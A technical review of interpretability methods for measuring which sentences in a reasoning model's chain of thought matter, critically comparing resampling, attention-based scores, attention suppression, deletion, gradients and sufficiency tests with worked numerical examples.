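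JeaniceK and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed facts from the indictment. The removal most affected sentences that restated those facts, usually early in the trace. They suggest masking the restatements along with the original, but didn't have time to try it. It is hard to decide what counts as a restatement, because a phrase like "that approach" can repeat a plan without sharing any of its important words.

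Testing random pairs would probably not be enough. Wei and colleagues' larger variant removes as many random pairs of steps as there are steps. In a trace of 144 sentences, that covers about 1 pair in 70, so it would usually miss the pair that matters. The method also fits a linear model, which adds the effects of two missing sentences and so can't represent a case where either sentence is enough.

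*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) handles repetition by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps made unreliable by small random changes to their numbers. The model has to answer right after the step, so later repetitions can't interfere. In the example above, sentence 3 would appear unimportant in the first test but important in the second, where sentence 1 contains a different number.

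Repetition doesn't always hide an effect completely. In the real trace, sentence 33 restates 419,430 immediately after sentence 32, yet the effect of sentence 32 still has visible peaks at sentences 46 and 59.

### Inputs the model has not met in training

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression makes the model process information unlike anything in its training. The model learned to predict text when its heads could attend to every earlier token. The mask leaves a gap of perhaps 29 positions that no later token can attend to, followed by text that may refer to what was there. With sentence 13 masked, later tokens cannot attend to the most obvious referent of "that approach". A large KL divergence may then reflect the gap disrupting the model's predictions rather than the model's use of the plan.

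Attention sinks could make this worse. Suppose no earlier word is useful to a head, so it puts a weight of 0.9 on the full stop of a sentence, and 0.06 and 0.04 on two words outside that sentence. Masking the sentence raises those two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head now adds ten times as much from each word. The predictions may change considerably even though the masked sentence contributed almost nothing.

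A comparison mask can show how much of an effect comes from blocking attention in general. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between options with names and descriptions, compares each knockout with others that block different kinds of connection in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* blocks the identity associated with a cultural item from attending back to that item and, as a control, does the same for an unassociated identity. For a reasoning trace, a reasonable control is to mask other sentences of similar length at a similar distance. If masking sentence 13 changes sentence 15 no more than these control masks do, the effect is poor evidence that the model needed the plan.

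Experiments that measure only the answer also need a comparison with masking other tokens. *KisMATH* (2025) suppressed attention to the tokens along a path of reasoning steps in grade-school arithmetic problems and found that the model became significantly less certain of its answer. This fits the idea that the model uses those steps, but blocking attention to any tokens could make the model less certain. The result supports the idea only to the extent that masking the same number of other tokens has a smaller effect.

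### Changes in wording

KL divergence measures any change in the model's next-token probabilities, whether or not the meaning changes. Suppose masking one sentence changes the probability of "So" from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of "Therefore" from 0.4 to 0.6. The divergence is 0.08. If masking another sentence lowers the probability of "19" from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises that of "20" from 0.1 to 0.3, the divergence is 0.12. The scores are similar, even though the first change is only stylistic and the second could alter the answer.

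Shared phrases cause a related problem. JeaniceK and colleagues found a link between sentences 3 and 19 of one trace, both of which contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". They suspect that the link may come from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict the words that followed it. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 in the base-16 trace could have the same explanation. Sentence 12 mentions a "leading zero" that might affect the count, and sentence 66 explains the discrepancy by "leading zeros". Sentence 12 may have supplied the idea behind that explanation, or it may mainly have made the phrase easier to predict.

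Wei and colleagues measure how much an intervention changes the log probability of the tokens the model actually wrote, which is a narrower measure than KL divergence. If the model wrote "19" and gives it a probability of 0.9 with and without the intervention, redistributing the other 0.1 raises the KL divergence but doesn't change their score. Their score is therefore more specific to the written sentence, but it doesn't separate wording from reasoning, since masking a sentence can make a particular phrase less likely without making its meaning less likely.

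### How averaging changes the ranking

The model also reads the earlier words of the sentence it is predicting. Once it has read "419,4", it can probably predict the rest of the number with little information from earlier sentences. An earlier sentence may therefore have a large effect on one or two tokens and almost none on the others, so the measured effect depends heavily on how the researcher averages over tokens.

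Suppose a later sentence has four tokens, and masking sentence X or sentence Y has these effects on them:

| Masked sentence | KL divergence at each token | Average | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 2.00 | 0.51 | −3.28 |
| Y | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

X has the higher plain average because it strongly affects one token, while Y has the higher average of logarithms because it has a small effect on every token. Logarithms also exaggerate differences between tiny effects. If the three small values for X fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the plain average would barely change, but the average of logarithms would fall to −6.73.

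Wei and colleagues report that Bogdan and colleagues' paper specifies the logarithm but the accompanying code leaves it out. They tried both versions and preferred the one without the logarithm, which better matched the model's behavior in their tests. Anyone comparing two sets of suppression scores needs to know which version produced each set.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, also leave out the logarithm. They use suppression scores to decide which parts of a reasoning model to protect when shrinking it. For each sentence, they average the KL divergence over all later tokens, then subtract the average score of the sentences before it. The subtraction is meant to correct for position, because early sentences can influence more of the text. But it can introduce a position effect of its own, because the first sentence has no sentences before it and keeps its full score.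 If every sentence had a raw effect of 1, the first would score 1 and the others 0.

### Deletion and gradients

Deleting a sentence and running the model on the shortened text is easier than masking the sentence, because it requires the model's output probabilities but no access to its attention. Wei and colleagues use deletion for this reason. JeaniceK and colleagues chose it because it was simpler to program, and they say it differs from masking only in the positions of the later tokens.

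Masking a sentence is nearly equivalent to deleting it, since in both cases no later token can attend to it. But deleting a 29-token sentence moves all the later text 29 positions closer to the text before the gap, and Qwen and Llama models compute attention partly from the distance between tokens. Masking keeps the original distances. After masking, the model also still predicts the next token from the masked sentence's last token, which can attend to the rest of that sentence. After deletion, it predicts the next token from the end of the sentence before. Deletion closes the gap in positions, so the input looks more like ordinary text, but a later phrase like "that approach" still has nothing to refer to.

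Gradients avoid the gap. Since the text is fixed and the model samples nothing, a researcher can calculate how a tiny change in the vectors of an earlier sentence would alter a later prediction. One backward pass gives this result for every earlier sentence. However, the effect of a tiny change doesn't always predict the effect of removing the whole sentence.

For example, let a be the strength of a sentence's contribution, from 1 (normal) to 0 (absent), and suppose that the model's probability for "19" is:

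P = 1 / (1 + e^−(6a − 2))

With the sentence at full strength, P is 0.98 and the gradient is about 0.11, which suggests that removing the sentence would lower P by 0.11. Removing it lowers P to 0.12, a drop of 0.86. The gradient is small because P is already close to 1, so weakening the sentence slightly makes little difference. Taking the gradient of the logit would avoid the problem in this example, where the logit changes in proportion to a, but a real model's logits may not. Gradients also miss repeated results, for much the same reason as masking does. If a second sentence contains the same number, weakening the first slightly hardly affects the prediction.

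## How closely the three measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues ran resampling, receiver-head scoring and attention suppression on the same 20 traces and correlated each pair of results. The correlations are only about 0.2, so the methods agree only weakly and often disagree about a particular sentence.

### The published correlations

To correlate two methods, a researcher needs both to score the same items. Receiver heads produce one score per sentence, while attention suppression and sentence-to-sentence resampling produce one score for each pair of sentences. To compare attention with the other two, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each sentence's effects on later sentences, leaving out the nearest four as they do for attention. For resampling they took absolute values first, so a sentence that makes later ones less likely counts as much as a sentence that makes them more likely. They could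 compare suppression with resampling pair by pair. In every case they calculated the correlation within each trace and then averaged over the traces:

| Comparison | Items ranked | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | Sentences | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

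The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.30 for the first row and 0.10 to 0.28 for the second. The last row has the highest correlation but covers few pairs. In a trace of 144 sentences, only 566 of the 10,296 pairs are fewer than five sentences apart.

The resampling scores in the table measure how a sentence changes the chance that particular later sentences appear, and none of these figures involves the final answer. Counterfactual importance, which ranks plans above calculations, does compare final answers. The correlation of 0.22 is therefore evidence that attention is weakly related to influence on later text, but not that attention can be used to identify the sentences that decide the answer.

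Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver-head scores may still be useful because they take little compute. But the correlation is 0.22, so many of the sentences that Hartman and colleagues label thought anchors from attention alone probably wouldn't rank near the top by resampling.

### A consistent sign and a weak association

Bogdan and colleagues call the association between attention and resampling "nominally weak/moderate" but stress its consistency. It is positive in 18 of the 20 traces, and the association between suppression and resampling is positive in 19. If two methods were unrelated, with positive and negative correlations equally likely in each trace, 18 or more positives would occur about once in 5,000 attempts. The traces come in pairs from ten problems, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

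The number of positive correlations is a poor measure of how strong they are, though. If we treat the sentences in a 144-sentence trace as independent, chance typically moves a rank correlation by about 0.08 in either direction. With a true correlation of only 0.10, the measured correlation would then be positive in about 88 percent of traces, or roughly 18 out of 20. A true correlation of 0.60 would give almost the same count.

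If two methods' scores were unrelated, the methods would put two randomly chosen sentences in the same order 50 percent of the time. Under a standard bell-curve model, a rank correlation of 0.22 raises this to about 57 percent, and one of 0.34 to about 62 percent.

Some of this agreement may not reflect influence. If two scores each correlated at 0.45 with a sentence's position in the trace, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20 between them. When the scores are for pairs of sentences, the distance between the sentences could also produce agreement. JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentences depend most on the sentence just before them, so any two methods that detect this would agree to some extent. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would remove this source of agreement.

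### How much can noise explain?

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the methods may capture different aspects of causality and that resampling gives noisy estimates. Both points are true, but noise explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to.

Resampling and suppression measure different things. Wei and colleagues call resampling the less "local" of the two because it generates new traces and so moves further from the text the model wrote.

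Two scores can even differ when they come from the same rollouts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, or alternatively 1 if the answer matches the one in the original trace. Suppose that the correct answer is 19 and the model produces these answers:

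| Answer | With the sentence | With a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 21 | 10% | 40% |

The sentence looks important by KL divergence, which is 0.42, but its advantage toward the correct answer is zero because it only changes which wrong answer the model gives.

Noise is easier to quantify. With 100 rollouts that keep a sentence and 100 that replace it, the difference in how often a later sentence appears has a standard error of about 0.04 if the later sentence appears in a tenth of rollouts, and 0.07 if it appears in half. In the trace about printing page numbers, Bogdan and colleagues list four earlier sentences as having a sizeable influence on sentence 32, "However, I need to check if 440-449 is fully included." Their effects are 0.06, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the smallest is hard to distinguish from zero. Sentence 83, which proposes checking the hundreds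 place again, raises the chance of a later check by 0.43, far more than sampling error could explain.

Random error makes two measures look less alike than they are. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, proposed a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent rounds of the same measurement. For resampling, this could mean scoring every sentence twice with fresh rollouts. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes:

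0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

Those reliabilities are invented. The closest published figures are the correlations of 0.67 and 0.60 for receiver heads, which measure how stable and how similar the heads are, not how repeatable a sentence's score is. Bogdan and colleagues do not report a reliability for the resampling scores, but their rollouts are public, so someone could calculate it by splitting each set of 100 into halves.

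The corrected figures are rough. Spearman derived the correction for linear correlations, not rank correlations, and it assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. Taking absolute values breaks that assumption, because a sentence with no effect on a later one would still get an average score of about 0.03 to 0.06 from sampling error alone.

Even so, they suggest that noise is not the main reason for the low agreement. Only resampling involves random draws. If someone repeats attention suppression on the same text with the same model, the scores come out the same apart from tiny rounding differences, so its reliability in this sense is close to 1. The table shows the corrected correlation between suppression and resampling for different reliabilities of resampling:

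| Reliability of resampling | Reliability of suppression | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Noise could hide a strong correlation only if the resampling scores were almost entirely noise. Neither the receiver-head method nor suppression uses sampling, so sampling error can't explain their low correlation of 0.19, which is about the same as the others. Either the two methods measure different things, or at least one has errors that repeating the measurement doesn't remove, such as those from attention sinks or from masking a sentence that later text refers to.

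### Self-checking sentences

The methods look more alike when we average the scores within each type of sentence, since plans and expressions of doubt score higher than calculations on both receiver-head attention and counterfactual importance. Self-checking sentences are the exception, with high attention but low counterfactual importance. The main chart of counterfactual importance in *Thought Anchors* omits them because it shows only the five most common types.

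Both results could be correct. In the base-16 trace, sentence 46 is "Wait, let me check my calculations again." The model then repeats the whole conversion and reaches 419,430 again. The decision to check shaped about a dozen sentences, so it makes sense for later sentences to attend to it. But the check confirmed the earlier figure, so it didn't change the answer.

Counterfactual importance may also underestimate how much checks matter. As Macar and colleagues argue, a model can write a removed idea again later, and models often check their work more than once. In the page-number trace, sentences 65, 69, 75 and 86 are all self-checks. Sentence 64, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raises the probability of each by 0.25 to 0.32. If a researcher removes sentence 65, the doubt in sentence 64 can still prompt another check, so the answer may not change even if the model needed to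 check at least once.

Counterfactual++ importance, which counts only rollouts where the removed idea never returns, could help separate these explanations. If self-checking sentences scored much higher on it, repetition was probably hiding their effect. If they still scored near zero, most checks in these traces probably only confirm results the model already had.

Agreement between types is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it contributes to the correlations of about 0.2. Plans and expressions of doubt make up 29.5 percent of sentences. Suppose they score one standard deviation higher than other sentences on two measures, and that the two measures are unrelated within each group. The difference between the groups would still produce a correlation of about 0.17. Both measures would tend to score plans above arithmetic, but they would not agree about which plan mattered. Calculating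 the correlations separately for each type of sentence would show whether this is happening.

### The base-16 trace

The case study in *Thought Anchors* applies all three methods to the base-16 trace. The model first gets 20 bits, then converts the number to decimal and gets the correct answer of 19, and finally attributes the discrepancy to a leading zero.

Each method highlights different parts of this:

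| Method | Sentences it highlights | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 13 | Proposes calculating the decimal value |
| Receiver heads | 20, 34, 42, 46, 59, 64 | Begin calculations and checks, confirm a result, or return to the answer of 20 |
| Attention suppression | Links from 12 to 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59 | Connect the first doubt to the conflict and its explanation, and the decimal result to its recheck |

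Sentences 46 and 59 appear in both the receiver-head and suppression lists. No sentence appears in all three lists. The receiver-head list has six sentences, and the suppression links involve seven. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the 74 sentences in the published transcript would share at least two sentences about one time in ten.

Receiver heads also highlight sentences 42 and 64, which are next to two that suppression highlights, 43 and 65. If adjacent sentences count as matches, four of the six receiver-head sentences match, which would happen with random lists only about 3 percent of the time. That is more impressive, but it relies on a rule chosen after seeing the lists. The lists also contain prominent examples rather than every sentence above a fixed cutoff, so neither calculation is a proper significance test.

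Bogdan and colleagues conclude that the techniques "yield a consistent picture of the reasoning trace's structure". The results do fit together, but mostly because each method contributes a different part of the picture. They could fit together in a similar way even if no two methods had highlighted the same sentence, so the fit is weak evidence that the methods agree.

This trace's reasoning is also unusually easy to follow without any measurements. When Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences, they also asked it in the same prompt which earlier sentences each one depends on. Comparing those answers with the suppression links would show how much of the structure is visible from the words alone. The case study is a good illustration of what the methods produce, but the averages over 20 traces are much better evidence of how far the methods agree.

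### A replication with criminal cases

JeaniceK and colleagues tried the methods on legal reasoning in a five-day project. They used Claude 4.5 Opus to write 92 fictional criminal cases and had reasoning models decide whether each defendant was guilty or innocent. Most of the analysis covers 18 ambiguous cases, in which each verdict came up three to seven times in ten attempts.

For resampling, JeaniceK and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 100 rollouts, then repeated the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five cases and ten rollouts. Some sentences again had much more influence than others, but the influential ones mostly recalled facts, whereas in the mathematics traces they were mostly plans or expressions of doubt. They suspect that the task explains the difference, since a verdict depends on weighing many facts, while a mathematics problem depends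 more on choosing a method. If so, the types of sentence that matter in mathematics may not be the ones that matter in other tasks.

The correlation between a sentence's average attention and its effect on the verdict was 0.23. Attention went mainly to recent sentences, and most of the influential sentences got less attention than average. The sentence that gives the verdict didn't consistently attend to the influential ones either.

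The correlations in the original paper weren't high, although JeaniceK and colleagues call them "high" when contrasting them with their own results. Their correlation of 0.23 is almost the same as Bogdan and colleagues' 0.22. The match shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the 0.23 is a linear correlation, uses plain average attention without selecting receiver heads, and concerns the verdict, not later sentences. JeaniceK and colleagues also say that they may have had too little data to tell a real gap between attention and influence from noise.

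They report very little overlap between the top-ranked sentences on different measures, but they judged this by eye on a few samples. They also ran resampling on the 70-billion-parameter model and deletion on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the lists could differ because the models differ. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods themselves disagree.

Even a single measure can give different results on different tasks. JeaniceK and colleagues found most of the receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B between layers 19 and 31, while Bogdan and colleagues, who tested the same model on mathematics, saw no trend toward late layers.

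### Earlier studies of disagreement

Researchers found low agreement between explanation methods well before they studied reasoning traces. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Michael Neely and colleagues followed up the argument about whether attention is explanation by comparing attention with five other methods of scoring words. These included LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline. They measured agreement on two kinds of language model using Kendall's τ, as Jain and Wallace had.

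In most cases, none of the methods agreed. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation with another method doesn't measure how good an explanation is, and recommended testing explanations in other ways. This seems right, because if attention disagrees with LIME, and LIME disagrees with Integrated Gradients, the low correlations don't show which of the three is wrong.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they mean by disagreement between two explanations and turned the answers into six measures. Two compare the order of a chosen set of features (the inputs that an explanation scores), and four compare only the features that each method ranks highest. For a reasoning trace, the features would be sentences.

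Suppose one method's top five sentences, in order, are 13, 12, 34, 46 and 59, and another's are 46, 12, 20, 59 and 42. The four measures for top features would work like this:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Sentences in both lists | 3 of 5 |
| Rank agreement | Sentences in both lists at the same rank | 1 of 5 |
| Sign agreement | Sentences in both lists with the same direction of effect | Needs signed scores |
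| Signed rank agreement | Sentences in both lists at the same rank and with the same direction | Needs signed scores |

Attention weights and KL divergences are never negative, so they can't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. Researchers would need a score like advantage to use the last two measures.

Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed on text, images and tables of data. The people they interviewed had no principled way to resolve the disagreements and often relied on personal preference or rules of thumb.

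Measures of top features would be especially useful for reasoning traces, because a correlation over all the sentences can hide how well two methods agree on the most important ones, which matter most to a reader. If two methods picked the same 12 of 144 sentences as the most important, but their orderings were unrelated both within those 12 and within the other 132, their rank correlation would be only 0.23. Two methods with a correlation of 0.22 whose agreement is spread over the whole ranking, as in the bell-curve model, would share about two of their top 12 sentences, compared with one by chance.

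The two methods would give the same top dozen sentences in the first case and mostly different ones in the second. The correlations that Bogdan and colleagues published are compatible with either case. The small overlap in the base-16 trace and in the legal project slightly favors the second, but counting the shared sentences in all 20 mathematics traces would be a much better test.

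## Testing attributions against the model's behaviour

When two attribution methods disagree, a third can't settle which is right, so researchers also test attributions by using them to intervene on the model's reasoning. If a method ranks a step highly, deleting that step should change what the model does next, and the model should be able to reach the answer from the highly ranked steps alone. The tests described here differ in what they change and what they measure, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

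### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve shows how quickly a later step becomes unlikely as a researcher deletes earlier text in the order that an attribution ranks it. Wei and colleagues delete the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20 percent of everything before the later step. A unit is a sentence or line of the question, or a paragraph of the trace or final answer. After each deletion, they measure the drop in log probability:

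drop after k deletions = average log probability of the step's tokens with all earlier units − the same average with the top k units deleted

A good ranking makes the drop large early, which increases the area under the curve. Wei and colleagues average the curves over all the units the model wrote, so most of the score comes from intermediate text rather than the final answer.

The invented trace from the masking example shows which attributions score well on the area measure. Sentences 1 and 3 both give the number 419,430, sentence 2 says the next task is to find the number of bits, and sentence 4 uses the number. Suppose the model gives 419,430 a probability of 0.95 in sentence 4 when sentences 1 to 3 are all present. The probability is 0.93 without sentence 1 alone or sentence 3 alone, 0.80 without sentence 2, 0.78 without sentences 1 and 2, 0.05 without sentences 1 and 3, and 0.04 without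 all three.

| Order of deletion | Drop after one | Drop after two | Drop after three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 3.17 | 1.95 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.02 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 4.55 |

Sentence 2 has the largest effect when deleted alone, so a method that tests one deletion at a time would rank it first. But deleting both copies of the number early gives more than twice the area. A method that detects that two sentences repeat each other can therefore score higher on a perturbation curve, as long as it ranks both near the top.

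### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues use these curves to evaluate AttriCoT, their own attribution method. It deletes each unit once, runs the model over the shortened text and records the average log probability of every later unit. It then fits a linear model to the results:

average log probability of a unit = baseline + the sum of the scores of the earlier units that are present

Suppose a unit has three others before it and an average log probability of −0.20. Deleting the first lowers the average to −0.50, deleting the second lowers it to −0.25, and deleting the third leaves it unchanged. The fitted scores are 0.30, 0.05 and 0, equal to the drops from these deletions, and the baseline is −0.55. In the default version, the scores equal the drops for any trace, because there are exactly as many distinct measurements as unknowns and the model fits them perfectly. Fitting matters only in the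 larger variant, which also deletes random pairs and increased the area by about 1 percent at most.

The comparison covers four reasoning models and five datasets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic. The closest competing method was a version of Bogdan and colleagues' suppression score, which ranks units by the KL divergence they cause. Wei and colleagues describe removing units from the text and realigning the remaining tokens, so this version apparently deleted units, whereas Bogdan and colleagues masked attention. The comparison therefore tests the KL measure more than attention suppression itself.

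On GSM8K, the areas were as follows:

| Ranking method | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 216.7 | 231.0 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| KL divergence, no logarithm | 181.8 | 195.6 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| KL divergence, with logarithm | 169.5 | 183.3 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best prompted language model | 153.5 | 135.8 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Single-layer attention intervention | 87.4 | 107.1 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
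| The same, after training | 111.4 | 101.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

The areas have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing methods on the same model and dataset. AttriCoT's area is 3 to 19 percent larger than that of KL divergence without the logarithm, depending on the model. AttriCoT does better than KL divergence in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where the area is 292.4 for KL divergence and 291.7 for AttriCoT. Both figures have standard errors of about 3, so this is effectively a tie.

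AttriCoT has a built-in advantage because the test uses the same deletions and log probabilities as AttriCoT does. The first point on each curve is the drop in log probability from deleting one unit, and AttriCoT ranks units by that drop, so no other ranking can do better at that point. When a step has only 20 units before it, the curve ends after four deletions, so the first point makes up a good part of it. KL divergence is at a disadvantage because the test ignores changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write.

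AttriCoT's result is still informative, because the effects of single deletions don't always predict the effect of deleting several units together, as the example above shows. The large areas suggest that such cases are not common enough to spoil the ranking. But the result is weak evidence that AttriCoT would beat KL divergence on a test with a different intervention, such as replacing steps instead of deleting them.

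The comparison also lacks the simple baselines of deleting units at random and deleting the nearest ones first. Wei and colleagues found that a step's influence on later steps falls rapidly over the first few steps and then levels off. A ranking based only on the order of a trace's units might therefore do fairly well, and without its area for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of any method's area comes from identifying the right steps.

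### The single-layer attention intervention

The method in the last two rows of the table doesn't rank units by their attention weights, so those results aren't evidence against attention. It sets the weights on a unit to zero in one layer, recomputes the outputs of the heads there, and passes the result to the output by a path that skips all later layers. It also ignores how the unit affected the vectors of the text between that unit and the later step. Wei and colleagues designed the method to take less computation than running the whole model again for every deletion.

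The trained version adjusts the short path to match AttriCoT's measurements on ten GSM8K problems, two of which were used to check the fit. Training raised the area for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but lowered it slightly for the other three models. The area also varied with the choice of layer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the untrained version's area ranged from 49.1 to 87.4 across the five layers tested, and the comparison uses the best layer.

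These figures show that blocking attention in a single layer is a poor substitute for deleting the text, at least with this short path. They don't show how well receiver-head scores would do, but anyone with the traces could find out by ranking the units by those scores and drawing the same curves.

### Sufficient subsets

The opposite approach is to find how few steps the model needs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) remove sentences from a trace while the model can still give the correct answer. They call what remains the core reasoning subsequence. They take a ranking that leads to a smaller core to be better at identifying the steps that matter.

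The core has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency. The researchers force five answers from the remaining text, of which at least four must be correct. By itself this would allow a core that consisted of one sentence giving away the answer, so they also require that the model finds the remaining text reasonably likely:

attainability = 1 − (perplexity of the subset − perplexity of the full trace) / (perplexity of the bare answer − perplexity of the full trace)

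Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so likely text has a low perplexity. Suppose the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5, the bare correct answer 6.0 and a subset 2.1. The subset's attainability is 1 − (2.1 − 1.5)/(6.0 − 1.5), or about 0.87, which is above the required 0.8.

Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved with its trace and got wrong at least four times out of five without it. They removed sentences that state the answer or are enough on their own to produce it, and dropped any trace that no longer led the model to the answer without them. They also cut each trace at the first point where the model could solve the problem, which excludes later checks. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, this left 121 of the 500 problems, and the part they analyzed averaged about half of the trace. The results therefore apply to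 traces the model needed, and to the part of each trace before the model could answer.

They then compared three ways of choosing what to remove:

- The gradient method uses gradients to estimate each sentence's influence on later ones. It discards sentences with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the trace, then tries to remove the rest from least to most influential.
- The judge method has Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, read the trace, discard the sentences that don't contribute and rank the others.
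- The random method tries to remove every sentence in a random order.

In each case, a sentence goes back in if removing it makes the core fail either requirement. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the analyzed text. HARP is a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

| Model | HARP: gradient | HARP: random | HARP: judge | MATH-500: gradient | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: judge |
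|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Random order produced a smaller core than the gradient method for OLMo-3 on HARP, an exception to the advantage that Nikankin and colleagues describe as consistent. The exception is uncertain, because an appendix gives 20.1 percent for what seems to be the same gradient-based core, which would make it smaller than the random-order core.

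More importantly, gradients beat random order by only 2 to 4 percentage points in the other nine comparisons. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on HARP, this means a core of roughly 17 sentences instead of 19. The procedure restores any sentence whose removal causes a failure, so even a useless ranking produces a fairly small core. Repeated checking accounts for most of the reduction, so the test is not very sensitive to the quality of the ranking.

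### What a small core rewards

Suppose a trace contains two partial sums, 393,216 and 26,214, and then a sentence that gives their total, 419,430. The model can find the number of bits from either the total or the two partial sums. If the procedure tries to remove the partial sums first, the core is only the sentence with the total. If it removes the total first, it has to keep both partial sums. A ranking therefore scores better if it puts summaries above the working that led to them, even though the model needed that working to write them.

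This may explain part of the judge's poor results. Gemini's prompt stated that restatements don't contribute to the answer, so it may have discarded compact summaries and kept the longer working. Removing sentences in random order also had more chances to find a small core, because it tested each one individually and used many more runs. The judge's larger cores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that its assessment of the trace was less useful than a random order.

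A small core is also weak evidence about the sentences outside it. If two sentences give the same number, the procedure keeps the one it tries to remove last, and the other looks removable. Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that such repetition is common. When they deleted one sentence and kept the rest, the model could still reach the answer in the vast majority of cases. Replacing the sentence with filler or a paraphrase usually made no difference either. A perturbation curve that measured only the final answer would therefore often be flat at the start, even though deleting the same sentences can change the probabilities of later text.

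The test also shares the main limitation of forced-answer importance, so it gives little credit to a method that ranks plans highly.

### Probes for importance

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity at a sentence predicts that the sentence will end up in the core. They trained probes on the model's vectors from all layers, averaged over the sentence's tokens. Half of the sentences in each test were removable, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The probes were right between 80 and about 84 percent of the time across all five models and both datasets.

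The vectors at each sentence depend only on the text up to that point, so the probes predicted importance without information from later sentences. When the model processed each sentence without the preceding text, accuracy fell to between 57 and 76 percent. Gemini, given the text but no activations, was right at most about 60 percent of the time, even with the whole chain. That comparison favors the probes, since they were trained on thousands of labeled sentences and Gemini was given none.

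The labels came partly from gradients, which depend on the same internal activity that the probes read, so the probes might have learned only to reproduce the gradient ranking. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by training new probes on labels from the random-order procedure. Accuracy was 80 to 83 percent on HARP and 75 to 80 percent on MATH-500, compared with about 50 percent with randomly assigned labels. The gradient ranking is therefore not the main source of the signal.

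The accuracies are probably somewhat inflated. The probes only had to separate sentences that the procedure discarded at once from those in the final core, because the less clear cases in between were not labelled. The researchers report the best accuracy on the evaluation data over 30 rounds of training. They also describe splitting the data by sentence rather than by trace, so sentences from one trace could appear in both the training and evaluation sets.

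It is also unclear whether a probe detects something about how the model produced its answer. Probes did about as well on the activations of a different model reading the same trace. Any capable model may represent the importance of steps when it reads mathematical text. A probe would still be useful for finding important steps, but its success doesn't show that the model used the information.

### Step advantage

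Both deletion tests leave later text in place that the model might never have written without the deleted step. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and the company Cohere instead compare predicted importance with total effects that they measure by resampling. Their measure is the advantage described earlier, a concept from reinforcement learning:

advantage of a step = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step)

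The second probability includes rollouts in which the model writes the same step again. In the earlier example of sentence 13, the model answers 19 in 90 percent of rollouts that keep the plan and in 74 percent of those that start before it, so the advantage is 0.16. But 60 percent of those earlier rollouts begin with the same plan in other words. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* includes a proof that dividing the advantage by the chance of writing something else gives the comparison with different steps:

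0.16 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40

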